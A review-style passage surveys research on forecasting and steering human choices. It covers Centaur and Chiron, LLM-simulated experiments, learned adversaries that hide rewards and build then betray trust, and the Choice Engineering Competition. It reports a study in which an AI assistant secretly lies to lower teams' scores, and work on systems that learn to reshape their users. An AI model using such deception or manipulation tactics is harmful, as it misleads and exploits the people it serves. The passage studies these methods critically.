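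In an ordinary population far fewer people die, so most of the warnings from an equally accurate model can be false. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 people die within four years, and that the model correctly classifies 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who survive. It will then give warnings for 156 people who die and 2,156 who don't, so 93 per cent of its warnings are false. An insurer could still profit from using the model to set prices for thousands of customers, but could not rely on it to predict whether a particular customer would die.

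Small everyday reactions are also hard to predict. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports a test in which language models played Serbian participants and predicted their reactions to social media posts. The predictions scored 0.29 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper argues that someone running thousands of such agents might still gain a consequential ability in aggregate, because the method needs no training data and little expertise. This is plausible if the agents' errors are independent. However, the paper also documents a positivity bias, and an error that all the agents share does not shrink as their number grows.

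### Hits and cascades

When people can see what others choose, even a forecaster who knows everyone's tastes may be uncertain of the outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this in their Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

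All eight worlds began with the same songs and similar people, so differences between them came from chance and copying. Popular songs became more popular in the worlds with visible counts, and which songs became popular varied from world to world. The songs that did best without social influence rarely did badly with it, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. One song came 26th out of 48 among visitors who chose independently, first in one of the social worlds and 40th in another. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by sorting the songs by popularity, success became more unequal and less predictable.

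In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin and colleagues (2016) looked for the same limit outside the laboratory. They tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using information about the users, the content and the users' past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. Their simulations of sharing on an artificial network showed that better forecasts were possible in principle, but only if the forecaster knew the quality of each post almost exactly and the posts differed little in quality.

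That bound applies to forecasts made before anything has spread. It also depends on the data and models of the time, and only the simulation provides evidence about what better data and models could do. The Music Lab provides stronger evidence of real unpredictability because it ran the same process eight times from the same starting conditions.

### Centaur: predicting the next choice

In laboratory games, a sequence model can predict people's moves surprisingly well from very little information. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2022) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. It used 8,257 sequences of nine moves, collected from published experiments. The network had two layers of only five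 units, and its input was just the two players' previous moves.

The network reproduced the share of people who cooperated in each round almost perfectly. It was less accurate on individual moves, with an average squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a standard time-series model. Lin and colleagues say that such decisions usually involve beliefs, desires and theory of mind, but their network represented none of these. They tested it on a random fifth of the same data, so the results don't show whether it could predict behaviour in games with new rules.

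Binz and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, and used the text to fine-tune Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta. The fine-tuned model, Centaur, takes an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far as input and gives a probability for each option the participant might choose next, so it forecasts individual people's choices one at a time.

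Centaur's average error for participants left out of its training data was 0.44, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. Established cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, averaged 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the cognitive models about 57 per cent. Centaur also predicted better than the models it was compared with when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a two-option task, and used a logic test unlike anything in the training data. They scored it on choices within each new task, which is different from forecasting how much a change to the task would change people's choices.

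The published criticisms mostly concern the claim that Centaur captures human cognition. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from several tasks or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have predicted "J". Centaur did best with the original instructions, but on some tasks it still predicted the human participants' choices better than the cognitive models did without them, apparently by using patterns in earlier choices. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven.

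These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less to someone who only wants to predict choices. If anything, Liu and Ding's result suggests that much of a forecast's accuracy can come from regularities such as people's tendency to repeat their choices.

Namazova and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical problem in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it generated a whole sequence of choices by itself, although Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike behaviour in some such simulations. In the main tests, Centaur received the participant's real choices at every step, so a mistake on one turn did not affect the next. In these simulations, each simulated choice becomes an input to the next one. Anyone planning a long series of messages or rewards in advance would have to use the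 model this way.

Related methods can also fail under new conditions. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) examined regressions that predict behaviour from a language model's numerical representation of a task description. These regressions passed the standard validation tests but could be very wrong about new experimental conditions, and sometimes reversed the true relationship. A manipulator who invents a new tactic is also working outside the conditions that produced the data.

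### Chiron: adding psychological measurement

Black-box predictors such as Centaur, according to Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, can learn shortcuts that generalise badly. Their remedy is to make the model measure psychological traits as well as predict behaviour. Their model, Chiron, started as an open language model called Qwen3.6, which they trained to do three things at once:

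- score a person on 109 traits, such as conscientiousness and anxiety, from questionnaire answers, essays or posts
- predict that person's answers to other questions
- generate the answers that a whole group would give in an experiment.

Chiron is closer to an explicit model of minds than Centaur is because its traits are named variables, although most of them are not beliefs or desires about anything in particular.

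Chiron got 52.2 per cent of answers right for new people in the 25 kinds of data used in its prediction training, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best rival, GPT-6 Sol. On four questionnaires absent from that training, its lead was smaller, at 39.1 per cent to 37.0, and on two of the four the lead was less than the standard error. The rival models also answered with their reasoning switched off. Most of Chiron's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the same questionnaires. Most of the behaviour it predicted was people's choice of answers on questionnaires.

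Measuring traits may not have improved the predictions. Chiron outperformed baselines that had neither its trait scores nor its behavioural training, so either could explain its advantage. The main results do not compare Chiron with the same model trained on the same behaviour without the trait scores, which would show whether the scores helped.

Ye and colleagues instead ran a test on hypothetical people. They changed three questionnaire answers, one at a time, to suggest more of a trait, then compared the trait score with Chiron's predicted answers to other questions about that trait. The two rose together in 99 per cent of steps. This shows that the two outputs draw on the same information, but they would also rise together if the trait score contributed nothing to the predictions.

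Chiron's results for groups are more impressive. Few researchers publish individual participants' answers, so Ye and colleagues edited answers generated by language models until their averages, spread and treatment effects matched the published figures from 63 experiments. They trained Chiron on these edited answers and tested it on 15 other experiments. It got the direction of the effect right in 38 of 42 comparisons, while competing methods got between 33 and 35 right.

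Chiron did even better at predicting the size of effects, which psychologists often measure as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. Its average error was 0.22, compared with 0.80 for the original Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for three frontier models. The frontier models did badly because their simulated people were too alike. If a message moves real people's answers by half a point and the spread is one point, d is 0.5. If a simulation gets the half-point shift right but has a spread of only a quarter of a point, d is 2.

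So Chiron can forecast averages and distributions for interventions that were not in its experimental training data. The evidence on effect sizes is thin, with only 25 effects from eight studies. Those studies were already published, so the original Qwen model may have been trained on their results. Chiron's average error is about as large as what psychologists conventionally call a small effect (d = 0.2).

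### Forecasting experiments before anyone runs them

Social scientists have long simulated populations. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes an early computer program that simulated American presidential elections and served much the same purpose as today's election forecasts. Language models have made the method inexpensive and applicable to almost any message a person can write.

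Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 treatments, such as short texts about climate change or vaccines, already tested in randomised trials. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) reports that the predicted effects in online survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones and were as accurate as human experts' predictions. The model did equally well on studies published after its training, so memorised results cannot explain its accuracy.

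These were forecasts of average effects. A high correlation means that the forecasts put the treatments in roughly the right order, but the size of every forecast effect could still be wrong. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect.

Exaggeration of this kind is common. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, simulated 156 published psychology experiments with three language models. The simulations reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but consistently overstated their size. They reproduced only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Anyone who wants to send different messages to different kinds of people needs to know about interactions, because they show how those people's responses differ. Results may be similar for field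 experiments. *The AI interviewer* cites a figure of about 78 per cent accuracy over 276 of them in economics. But where a study uses published results, the model's training data may already include them.

Simulated people can also resemble real ones while responding wrongly to a treatment, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects in social science experiments* (2026) warns. A simulation might match how many people support a tax, broken down by age and party, and still misjudge which advertisement would change their minds. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people.

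*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the best test so far. Vivalt gave language models economists' registered trial plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results appeared only after the models' training data ended, and she checked for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and the press. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, of which 862, from 21 papers, were a fair test of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

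Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 that resulted from forecasting no effect every time. Its forecasts exaggerated effects only slightly. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, between 75 and 83 per cent of results fell inside their 80 per cent prediction ranges.

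These are forecasts of averages, sometimes for subgroups, and the interventions were new to the models. The sample favours trials with detailed plans and results that Vivalt could match and standardise. She could do this for only about a tenth of the questions she began with, and such trials may be easier to forecast than most.

The errors are also large compared with the effects of mass persuasion. In the charity example, 4 per cent of people gave, so the standard deviation of a single person's response was about 0.2, and an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about one percentage point. The letter's effect was only half a point. If Astra's typical error applied there, the charity could not use its forecast to tell a letter that worked from one that did nothing.

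A language model has no variable defined as a belief, but it was trained on text in which people often explain each other's motives. Its success at forecasting experimental results therefore doesn't show that behavioural records alone would be enough to forecast them.

### Does a good forecast give power?

One can know from a register that a man is likely to die, or from his Likes that he is conservative, without knowing what would change his behaviour (for the reasons, see the section on theory).

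People can also have influence without an accurate forecast, as the Music Lab researchers showed. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let the download counts build up from real downloads, then reversed the ranking so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although some of the best songs recovered. The researchers could not have forecast the exact final chart in either experiment, but they could still move a chosen song up it by changing the download count shown to listeners.

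An experimenter can measure a small effect on a group even when nobody can predict the group's total. Suppose half of the million potential petitioners, chosen at random, receive a reminder, and the week's news raises or lowers everyone's chance of signing by a percentage point. The news affects both halves, so it largely cancels when the experimenter subtracts one rate from the other. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.0475 / 500,000), or about 0.04 percentage points. A reminder that adds a fifth of a point will show up clearly, although the forecast of total signatures is likely to miss by thousands. If people in the two halves talk to each other, some of the effect will spread from one half to the other, which is why the Music Lab kept its worlds separate.

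Forecasts of treatment effects can make a manipulator more powerful by reducing the number of trials needed on real people. Suppose a campaign has 100 possible messages whose true effects follow a bell curve. The best message will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If forecasts have a correlation of r with the true effects, the message with the highest forecast will be, on average, about 2.5r standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.1 standard deviations when r is 0.85, which is most of what the campaign could gain by testing all 100 messages perfectly, and 1 standard deviation when r is 0.4.

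However, the figure of 0.85 comes from treatments on many different topics. Variants of a single message usually differ much less, so they are harder to rank. Hewitt says he would simulate a study first and use the results to support his own judgement. The campaign could do the same, then test the few most promising messages on real people.

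## Laboratory experiments: learned models that steer people's choices

The surest way to find out whether a model can be used to change people's choices is to test it on people, which is fairly easy in a laboratory. Researchers can fit a model to players' recorded choices, use it to compute how to push players towards a chosen action, and then see whether this works on new players.

### Building an adversary from recorded choices

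Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three simple games. They took the idea from image recognition, where a change to a picture that is too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify it. They wanted an automatic way to find similar weaknesses in human choice. For each game they followed the same steps:

1. They collected records of people playing the game when nothing in it was adapting to them.
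2. They fitted a small neural network, the learner model, to these records. On each turn it takes in the player's last action, the reward for it and whatever is on the screen. It then updates a short list of numbers, its internal state, and gives a probability for each action the player might take next.
3. They froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls the rewards or the pictures, and it scores whenever the learner model does what the researchers have chosen.
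4. They let the adversary loose on new people. In two of the games, the learner model followed each person's choices and passed its internal state to the adversary, which used it to decide what to do next.

The researchers needed a model for the third step because training an adversary takes hundreds of thousands of practice steps, which is impractical with human players but easy with a simulated one.

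The learner model is a sequence model, since nobody has labelled its internal state. Whether such a state amounts to a model of a mind is a question for the tests of the models themselves. The networks fitted to people were also tiny, with ten units for the first game, eight for the second and three for the third, according to Dezfouli and colleagues' *Supplementary Information*.

### Hiding the rewards on the other button

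The first game was Dan and Loewenstein's task, which has two buttons, 100 turns and exactly 25 rewards for each button. Before each turn, the adversary sets whether each button will give a reward, and it cannot change this after the player chooses. Its score is the share of turns on which the player presses the target button.

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on simulated players. They generated choices from 1,000 Q-learners, fitted a learner model to the choices and trained an adversary against that model. The adversary got Q-learners to press the target button on 73.4 per cent of turns. Dan and Loewenstein's adaptive schedule had reached 70 per cent against the same kind of player, but they had given their network an exact description of how the player learned. With enough records, an adversary working from behaviour alone did at least as well as a network given that description.

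For the human version, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to the choices of 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's published data. They then recruited 157 new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. These players chose the target button 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76.4 per cent when the adversary was tested in simulation.

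Equal numbers of rewards can produce such unequal choices because of their timing, as some invented figures show. Suppose a player has a 95 per cent chance of pressing button 1 on fifty of the turns and a 60 per cent chance on the other fifty. An adversary that can distinguish the two kinds of turn puts all the rewards for both buttons on the first kind. The player then collects about 24 of button 1's rewards and about one of button 2's. She sees button 1 rewarded on 31 per cent of her presses and button 2 on 6 per cent.

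If her chance of pressing button 1 were the same on every turn, timing the rewards would have no effect, and each button would give a reward on 25 per cent of presses on average. The adversary therefore depends on predicting one person's next choice, unlike the headline algorithm, which needed only averages.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the human-trained adversary against the learner model to examine its strategy. The adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target button. Once the simulated player had settled there, it assigned rewards to the other button, where the player was unlikely to find them. It also made rewards on the target button less frequent, which saved some for later and hardly weakened the player's preference. When the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target button more often until the player returned.

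Another tactic worked on players who tended to alternate between buttons. Such a player might try the other button, win nothing, and go back to the target on the next turn. The adversary placed a reward on the other button for that next turn, so the player missed it. The adversary learned these tactics during training because they raised its score.

This looks like manipulation under the working definition in the opening section. The player is trying to find out which button pays better, and the adversary selects her evidence so that she gets the answer wrong, because this makes her press the target button. The adversary has no variable for her beliefs, but it works in large part by giving her a false belief.

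The 50 per cent benchmark makes the result look a little more impressive than it is. The competition described below showed that a schedule fixed in advance, with no adversary, can also produce a strong preference in this task. A better measure of the adversary's effect is its margin over such schedules, which is nearer to 6 points than 20.

### Causing errors without seeing the player

The second game tests whether people can stop themselves from acting. On each of 350 trials, the player sees a picture and must press the space bar if it is a "go" picture, such as an orange circle, or do nothing if it is a "no-go" picture, such as a blue triangle. Nine trials in ten are "go", so pressing becomes a habit. Normally the no-go pictures appear at random. The adversary can rearrange them to cause as many mistakes as possible, but cannot change their number.

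In this game, Dezfouli and colleagues gave the adversary no information about the player, only the current trial number and a count of the pictures shown so far. It applied the same rule for ordering pictures to everyone, regardless of whether they had made mistakes. This is the purest population-level case among the experiments with a learned adversary.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 770 people who had seen the pictures in random order. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order. That is 23 per cent more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The researchers acknowledge that the increase may seem modest, but argue that any effect is an achievement in such a simple game, where the adversary can adjust only the order of two pictures.

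The adversary put more of the no-go pictures towards the end, probably because the people in the original data made more errors on them as the game went on. It still had to spread them out enough to keep players in the habit of pressing, because players would only need to stay alert for a short time if the pictures were tightly clustered.

Dezfouli and colleagues collected the random-order data before the adversarial data instead of assigning players to conditions at random, so part of the difference could come from who signed up for each. They also excluded anyone in either condition who made 32 or more errors. If the adversary pushed some people over that limit, the comparison understates its effect.

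This easily fits the definition of manipulation, because the player was trying to avoid errors and the order of the pictures gave her no reason to make more of them. Yet the effect required only knowing when a habit is strongest, and she didn't have to believe anything false. A designer who wanted people to tap "accept" by reflex could use the same kind of information.

### Building trust and spending it

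The third game most closely resembles a confidence trick. An investor and a trustee play ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives 20 units of money and sends any part to the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled sum as he likes. Both do well if the investor sends a lot and the trustee returns a fair share, but the trustee can always keep everything.

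Humans played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, returning 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent each time. Dezfouli and colleagues collected data for the learner model by having 232 people play with a trustee that chose among these five options at random. People generally invested more after a larger repayment. The researchers then used the same learner model to train two adversaries, called MAX and FAIR. MAX scored a point for every unit it kept. FAIR scored nothing until the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings.

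The MAX adversary earns more from trusting investors but has to pay to make them trusting. In an invented example that uses repayment rates available to the adversary, a cautious investor sends only 4 units, which are tripled to 12. The adversary returns 75 per cent, so she gets 9 back and it keeps 3. If this persuades her to send 16 units next time, they become 48. The adversary then returns 25 per cent, so she gets 12 back, a loss of 4, and it keeps 36. The adversary learned this pattern in the experiment. It made high repayments in the early rounds, particularly to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

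Against 209 new investors, MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee or the FAIR adversary. Against another 155, FAIR left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either of the others. No repayment can make a round equal if the investor sends fewer than 5 of her 20 units, because she keeps more than 15 and the trustee has fewer than 15 to share. FAIR therefore also repaid generously at first to raise investments, rather than splitting the money equally in every round. Once an investor sent 10 units, it could return about a third of the resulting 30, leaving each player with about 20.

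Psychologists use this game to study trust, and people who play it well usually talk about what the other player intends. The learner model had no component labelled trust or intention. It had three units and was trained on 2,320 decisions, which was enough for another network, the adversary, to learn how to win people's cooperation and when to betray it. The adversary could also use the model to learn how to bring about a fair result, so the model determines how far the adversary can steer people but not toward which outcome.

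The experiment doesn't show that the adversary could do the same in a conversation, where a human trustee would normally explain himself, apologise or make promises, and the investor could ask questions. Here each player saw only amounts of money, so the adversary just had to learn how people respond to those amounts.

### An adversary built for the wrong learner

An adversary exploits particular habits, so it should do worse against players with different ones. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this in the two-button game by swapping their two adversaries. The one trained for humans got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target on only 55.2 per cent of turns. The one trained for Q-learners reached 58.1 per cent against the learner model fitted to humans. Against the learner models they were trained on, the adversaries had reached 76.4 and 73.8 per cent. This result covers only simulated players,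 but it agrees with Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, in which a schedule designed for the wrong kind of player hardly worked.

The difference in tactics explains why. A few early rewards kept a Q-learner's preference for the target at 70 to 80 per cent through the first half of the game, as long as the learner won nothing on the other button. The adversary could therefore save most of its rewards for the second half, when it had to use up the other button's rewards. Against the learner model fitted to people, the adversary needed an opening run of rewards and had to restore the preference after every lapse, so an adversary without these tactics is poorly suited to people.

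The adversary also did somewhat worse against people than in simulation, in both the trust game and the button task. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. A deeper problem, they say, is that the learner model was trained only on ordinary play, whereas the adversary may create situations that never occurred there, in which the model's predictions can be badly wrong.

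Training makes this worse than an ordinary gap in the data. The adversary searches for whatever makes the learner model choose the target, and some of what it finds will be errors in the model instead of weaknesses in people. A flexible model has more room for such errors, so Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small. To address related problems of experimental design, they propose testing the result on people, adding those people's choices to the data, refitting the model and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge, but they did not try it. It would require a steady supply of people to experiment on, so the model reduces the need for live trial and error but does not remove it.

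### The Choice Engineering Competition

In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced the Choice Engineering Competition, an international contest that also used the two-button task. It pitted "choice engineers", who designed their reward schedules with a quantitative model of choice, against "choice architects", who used psychological principles and intuition. The contest had a static track, in which a schedule fixed every reward in advance and was the same for all players, and a dynamic track, in which a schedule could respond to each player's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people, each of whom played against one schedule, and assigned more players to the schedules that were doing best.

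The two published accounts of the result seem to contradict each other. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule was designed with a model called CATIE and beat schedules designed with Q-learning or intuition alone. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that an algorithm called RaCaS, based on a psychological idea, beat every other entry.

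Both claims can be true if they concern different tracks. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues mention that a 2023 preprint of the organisers' results described the static track. If the 2025 ranking has the same scope, CATIE won among schedules fixed in advance, and RaCaS won among those that could adapt and also beat every fixed schedule.

#### CATIE and the static track

CATIE is a cognitive model by Ori Plonsky, who co-wrote the organisers' paper, and Ido Erev. The name stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration, tendencies that the model combines. Inertia, for example, is the tendency to repeat the last choice. Q-learning has no separate part for inertia or for following trends. The CATIE schedule worked better on people than the Q-learning schedules did, so CATIE is probably closer than Q-learning to how people choose in this task.

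A schedule designed by good intuition did almost as well, however. *Behind RaCaS*, by one of that algorithm's two original designers, says that they also entered static schedules. They put the target button's rewards early to make a good first impression. They left the other button's rewards until late and hid some of them on turns just after a win, when people seldom switch. Their better static schedule produced a preference of about 64 per cent, not significantly different from the winner's.

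The two versions of RaCaS averaged 70.4 and 69.2 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their lead over the top static schedule were 3 to 8 points and 2 to 7 points, so the winner's score must have been about 65 per cent. CATIE may well have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group, as the university stated, but two people relying on intuition came within about a point of it.

#### RaCaS and the dynamic track

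The two designers of RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick) got the idea while trying out static schedules on colleagues in their laboratory. Players kept telling them that they had worked out the logic. The designers concluded that players enjoyed the feeling of understanding a pattern and might stay with a button for the sake of that feeling.

The algorithm rewards presses of the target button in a regular pattern that slowly changes. At first every second press wins, then every third, fourth and fifth, and towards the end the gaps shrink again. If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops and resumes only when she returns to the target. After ten presses in a row without a reward, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern. It assigns rewards to the other button mainly when the player seems committed to the target, and leaves any that remain for the last turns.

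Among the 262 people who faced either version, the average preference for the target was 69.8 per cent. This result cannot establish that people value regularity for its own sake, although Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. RaCaS also hid the other button's rewards very effectively, so the target button was more rewarding in the players' experience, and even a player with no interest in patterns might have come to prefer it. A fair test would compare RaCaS with an algorithm that hides rewards equally well but rewards players at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from a sense of control, a dislike of risk or direct reinforcement.

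This hardly matters to someone who only wants to steer people, because RaCaS worked whether or not its designers were right about why. They used theory of mind to devise the algorithm, but the algorithm itself counts presses and rewards.

#### Psychology, models and records compared

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same task, recruited players from the same website and paid them the same, so their result can be compared with those from the competition.

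| Schedule | What its designers relied on | Adapts to the player? | Choices of the target button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' better static entry | Psychological intuition | No | About 64% |
| Top static entry, apparently CATIE | A cognitive model | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS | Psychological intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Recorded choices | Yes | 70% |

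These figures come from separate groups of players, so differences of a point or so are not meaningful. But the adversary, which had only records of behaviour, did as well as the best design from an open competition among psychologists and modellers. The static schedules, which are strictly population-level, produced about three quarters of the shift from an even split to 70 per cent. Responding to the individual added about 5 points.

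The competition compared psychology with mathematics less cleanly than its organisers intended. CATIE is a mathematical summary of psychological findings, and RaCaS's designers adjusted their entry by repeatedly testing it on people they knew. An entry's score also depends on how skilfully its designers turned their idea into a schedule. A weak result for Q-learning, for instance, might come from a poor model of people or from a poor search through the possible schedules.

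### Cognitive theory against data in human-AI teams

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compares a cognitive model with a purely data-driven one as the basis for misleading people. Teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that secretly tried to lower their score. In 12 teams, the assistant decided when to lie by using a cognitive model of how trust grows and shrinks. In the other 13, it used a neural network fitted to records of how players had divided their trust.

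The data-driven assistant did significant harm compared with earlier rounds without an attack (p < 0.01), but the cognitive one did not (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

With only 25 teams, this is weak evidence for a general rule. A p-value of 0.12 from 12 teams is compatible with a real effect. The two assistants also differed in more than their models of people. The cognitive one planned through to the end of the game and aimed to maximise the damage it did compared with having no AI, with an added penalty to make up for the model's weaknesses. The data-driven one looked five rounds ahead and aimed for a low score. Either difference could have affected the result. In the published version (2026), Musaffar and colleagues are more cautious about prediction, writing that the cognitive model "does not lag too far behind". It is fair to conclude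 that the assistant did not need a psychological theory to mislead people, but not that such a theory is a handicap.

### Who is easiest to steer?

In the competition, players who faced RaCaS varied widely around the 70 per cent average. Some pressed the target button almost all the time, while others showed little or no preference. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues tried to explain such differences by analysing data, apparently from Dezfouli and colleagues, on a two-button task and a go/no-go task with learned adversaries.

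They replaced the original networks with even smaller ones of four units to see what the internal state was doing. If a player keeps pressing one button and never wins, the network's prediction of what she will do next shifts with each press and eventually settles at a level called a fixed point. For one of the buttons, the fixed point was −0.24 on a log-odds scale (a probability of about 44 per cent) with ordinary rewards and +1.11 (about 75 per cent) with the adversary.

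George and colleagues found no such shift in how players responded to winning (p = 0.396). The adversary had changed only what people did after an unrewarded choice. This fits the tactic of making rewards less frequent, because a player who is used to unrewarded presses of the target button has little reason to switch after another one.

George and colleagues also report that a player's fixed point at baseline predicts how susceptible she is, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36 per cent of players resisted the adversary, and these players tended to be almost indifferent between the options at baseline. The researchers conclude that one could identify vulnerable people before any manipulation begins.

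That conclusion needs more support. The slope of the relationship was −0.86, meaning that a player whose baseline was one unit higher moved 0.86 units less. If susceptibility here means the change from a player's baseline, an adversary that brought everybody to about the same level would produce a slope close to −1. Measurement error also pushes the slope towards −1, because a baseline that is too low by chance makes the later change look too big. A convincing test would measure new players' baselines, predict who will resist, and only then expose them to the adversary.

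If the prediction held up, a manipulator could pick out susceptible people from their record of choices, without a personality test or other psychological profile. George and colleagues suggest that auditors could use the same small network to detect possible manipulation, by fitting it to an online service's logs and looking for users whose fixed points have drifted outside the normal range. Such drift would be a reason to investigate, although people's habits can also change because a service has got better or worse.

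### Small tasks and small stakes

An adversary can steer people without any explicit model of their mental states, at least in games like these. This is partly because the games are so small. The player chooses between two actions or, in the trust game, decides how much of 20 units to send, and she faces the same kind of decision ten, a hundred or several hundred times. The adversary can measure success within a second of her choice. It also controls every reward or picture she sees, and nobody else is trying to influence her.

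Under these conditions, a small dataset covers most of the situations that can arise. The learner model for the two-button game was trained on about 48,000 choices, and the one for the trust game on far fewer. A political campaign or a fraudster faces far more possible situations, most of which nobody has recorded. The adversary's fall to 55 per cent against an unfamiliar learner suggests how quickly an advantage can disappear outside the data.

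The stakes were small too. Players in the two-button experiments received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, and an investor in the trust game who kept all her money would have earned two dollars. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that RaCaS players who chose fairly evenly between the buttons collected 28 rewards on average, and the rest 24.6. Being steered was associated with a loss of about three and a half cents, which is hardly enough to justify the effort of checking the other button more often. At ten dollars a reward, the gap would be $34, and people might explore more, become suspicious or concentrate harder. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect would remain if the stakes were higher.

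Results from outside the laboratory give some reason to doubt that the effect would be as large there. RaCaS players' choices differed from an even split by 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large by psychologists' conventions. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. It put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They suggest that their own figure is a lower limit, because they chose many details of RaCaS arbitrarily and could improve them. That may be true of the two-button game, but a nudge usually gets one chance to affect a decision that other people and circumstances also affect, whereas RaCaS had a hundred chances and no competing influences.

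## Simulations and training experiments: manipulation that arises from optimising behaviour

Researchers gave each laboratory adversary a specific goal, such as getting people to press a particular button. Developers of commercial systems often reward them instead for clicks, viewing time or approval, and expect the systems to increase these by giving people what they want. But a system could also increase clicks by changing what people want, even if nobody told it to.

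### Changing the users instead of serving them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study changes that a system causes in its own data, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A news site that predicts clicks might make them easier to predict by narrowing readers' interests or driving away readers whose clicks are hard to guess, which is "steering" in the terms of performative prediction. Such a shift isn't always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes.

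A system may have an incentive to cause a shift but never act on it, because its training method does not detect the benefit. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they designed very small tasks, or "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal it.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers on every round. Both average zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best forecast for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average penalty of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number reduces the penalty to about 1.25. A learner that does this forecasts the second number less accurately to make the first easier to predict.

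Ordinary training passed the test. It moves each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error on the current round, and on that round 0.5 is a worse forecast than zero. The benefit of forecasting 0.5 comes one round later, and ordinary training never links it to that forecast.

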